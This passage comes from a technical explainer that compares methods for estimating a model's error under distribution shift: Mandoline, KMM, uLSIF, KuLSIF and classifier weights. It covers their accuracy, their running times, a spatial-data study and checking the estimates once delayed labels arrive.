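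Mandoline's accuracy depends on which slices the user thinks to include. Chen and colleagues tested it on a harder target, HANS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Half of these pairs have no implication between the two sentences, compared with only 1.7% of such pairs in SNLI. The researchers moved 1% of HANS into the source because the two would not otherwise overlap. With one slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty cut the error to 5.9 points, and adding a slice from a BERT classifier trained to separate source from target cut it to 0.6. They did not report results for KMM or uLSIF on this task.

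When the slices came only from the model's own predictions and uncertainty, no one had to study the data to define them. For three film-review sentiment models, the average estimation errors were between 0.2 and 4.7 points on four other text datasets, including a set of Twitter messages on which accuracy fell by up to 23 points.

These tests are thin evidence for ranking KMM and uLSIF. The three tasks include 17 combinations of model and target, but only five different pairs of source and target. Most settings were defaults or fixed values, KMM and uLSIF were run on subsets of the data for two tasks, and the uLSIF software differed between tasks. KMM beat uLSIF on MNLI, uLSIF beat KMM on CivilComments, and they tied on CelebA. The tests show that untuned kernels on raw network features can leave the estimate close to the source error, and that using a few well-chosen features can fix this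 for KMM. The language models were small classifiers with two or three possible answers, so the results may not carry over to models that write free text.

### Running times

In theory uLSIF needs far less computation than KMM. Chen and colleagues measured the total time to evaluate one model, in seconds:

| Task | Mandoline | Classifier | KMM | uLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 32 | 185 | 361 |
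| CivilComments | 37.6 | 158 | 306 | 371 |
| SNLI to MNLI | 0.05 | 0.25 | 63 | 13 |

uLSIF was slower than KMM on two of the three tasks. A likely reason is that uLSIF software usually searches a grid of widths and penalties, while KMM ran with one setting. (The tasks also ran on different machines, so only times within a row are comparable.) Either way, both methods took at most about six minutes, which hardly matters if someone evaluates a model once a month.

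In Kanamori and colleagues' 2009 tests, KMM took 3.5 times as long as uLSIF on the small datasets used for weighted training. It took 751 times as long in outlier detection, where the datasets were larger and the software was different. uLSIF was about five times as fast as kernel logistic regression when both searched the same grid of 81 settings.

The KuLSIF paper gives times for larger samples, and the table shows three of the ten cases, in seconds. The methods timed in the three columns all produce the same weights.

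| Dataset | Source inputs | Target inputs | KuLSIF, iterative solver | KuLSIF, direct solution | KMM for a weight function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 1,327 | 2,775 | 6 | 1.5 | 58 |
| Waveform | 3,032 | 6,168 | 53 | 17 | 1,714 |
| Ringnorm | 6,933 | 7,067 | 145 | 178 | 4,346 |

The iterative solver's running time grew roughly with the square of the source sample size and the direct solution's with the cube, so the iterative solver is faster on large samples. The last column does not cover the original KMM program.

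### Kernel mean matching on spatial data

*Kernel mean matching enhances risk estimation under spatial distribution shifts* (Serov, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev, 2026) tests KMM for estimating the error of fixed models when the labelled data cluster in some places and the target data are more spread out. It compares KMM with an unweighted estimate, with weights from a ratio of separate density estimates, and with weights from a gradient-boosting classifier. It does not test uLSIF.

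The KMM tests set the cap at 1,000, high enough to have no effect, and required the weights to average exactly 1. The kernel width follows a variant of the median rule, $\sigma^2=m/\log n_s$, where $m$ is the median squared distance between the $n_s$ source inputs. Two inputs at the median distance then have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n_s}$, or about 0.02 with 3,000 inputs. The ordinary median rule gives 0.61, so this kernel is much narrower, and it narrows further as the sample grows.

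The simulations used 10,000 source and 10,000 target points in two to four dimensions, mostly drawn from mixtures of normal distributions, and each setting was repeated 100 times. The model was a gradient-boosting regression, and the loss was squared error. The table gives the estimate's average error in four dimensions as a percentage of the true target error.

| Source → target | No weights | Density estimates | Classifier | KMM |
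|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the area → whole area | 79.6 | 98.6 | 93.9 | 75.0 |
| Whole area → half the area | 94.5 | 70.7 | 82.3 | 66.5 |
| One cluster → many | 91.0 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 87.5 |
| Many clusters → one | 54.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 41.3 |
| Uncorrelated → correlated features | 27.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Correlated → uncorrelated features | 71.5 | 84.6 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Clusters → uniform | 51.0 | 86.6 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
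| Uniform → clusters | 10.4 | 12.4 | 35.1 | 4.2 |

KMM had the smallest error in every row, and also in two and three dimensions, but it was accurate only when the source covered the target, as in the fifth and last rows. Elsewhere, all four estimates were poor. In the first and third rows, much of the target lies where the source has few or no points, and KMM was off by 75% and 87.5%, only slightly better than no weights.

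Two tasks used real data. One was to predict whether three wild plants occur at locations in and around Finland, using 19 climate variables, with earlier years as the source and later years as the target. The other was to tell B cells from myeloid cells, another type of immune cell, in images of tumour biopsies. Serov and colleagues trained four kinds of model and estimated their log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The table gives the percentage errors with all the features.

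| Data and model | No weights | Density estimates | Classifier | KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, gradient boosting | 72 | 175 | 49.2 | 39.5 |
| Plants, logistic regression | 192 | 543 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Plants, random forest | 82 | 262 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Plants, neural network | 80 | 252 | 36.7 | 34.6 |
| Immune cells, gradient boosting | 103 | 6,686 | 79.4 | 66.4 |
| Immune cells, logistic regression | 92 | 1,611 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
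| Immune cells, random forest | 130 | 662 | 86.5 | 85 |
| Immune cells, neural network | 123 | 6,618 | 75.3 | 71.3 |

KMM again had the lowest error in every row, but it beat the classifier by less than 3 percentage points in five of the eight. With the logistic regression for plants, their errors were nearly equal. At KMM's lowest error, 34.6%, the estimate of a true loss of 0.50 would be about 0.33 or 0.67. When the immune-cell data was reduced to three features, no method came close to estimating the neural network's loss. The errors were 98.9% without weights, 98.5% with the classifier and 97.1% with KMM.

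Two features of the design favoured KMM. First, Serov and colleagues fitted KMM's weights to the same target inputs on which they computed the true loss, but fitted the density estimates and the classifier to a separate part of the target data. KMM could therefore correct for the particular target sample as well as for the shift. Someone who wants the error on a specific batch of inputs can also fit KMM to that batch, but could fit a classifier to it too.

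KMM's other advantage was normalisation, because its weights had to average 1, while the estimates from the density ratio and the classifier were plain sums divided by the number of examples. An error of 6,686% means that the estimated loss was nearly 68 times the true loss. A self-normalised estimate can never exceed the largest loss in the sample, so normalising would have removed at least some of these extremes. Normalising would also have helped where nearly all the density weights were close to zero. Such near-zero weights probably explain the many errors just below 100% in the simulations.

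Serov and colleagues also tested whether the estimates help choose between models. They trained 200 models with random settings, kept those that separated the classes reasonably well on the target, and picked the five with the lowest estimated loss for each method. With all the features, the average true loss of KMM's five picks was lower than that of the models picked without weights, by 29% for plants and 23% for immune cells. It was also lower than that of the classifier's picks, by 18% and 15%. The initial filter used target labels, so a user without labels would start from a worse pool. The results were noisy with only three picks, and the differences between methods were smaller with ten.

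Classifier weights beat KMM on all three monitoring datasets in the same group's later study of dependent examples, described in the previous section. KMM's consistent win in the spatial study therefore doesn't settle whether it is better than a classifier, even for environmental data.

### Scoring an estimate when the labels arrive

Users whose labels arrive late can test either method on their own data once they have the labels. Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, applied this test to a labour statistic instead of a model's error. They wanted to estimate the share of Japanese job changers whose pay rose by more than 10%, which the government publishes 6 to 13 months late. A private employment agency has such data immediately, but the data cover less than 5% of job changers, and the agency's clients are younger (31 on average against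 40) and more often have a degree (79% against 35%).

Researchers corrected the agency's data with density ratios and compared the result with the official figure once it was available. They also required the correction to be more accurate than a simple forecast, which scales the last official figure by the change in the agency's own uncorrected figure since then.

The bank with its late fraud reports could do the same. Suppose that in the last month with complete labels, its model's error was 17.5% in deployment and 10% on the source data, and that the source error is now 12%. The simple forecast is 17.5% × 12/10 = 21%. Each month the bank can record this forecast next to the KMM and uLSIF estimates, then see which was closest when the chargebacks arrive.
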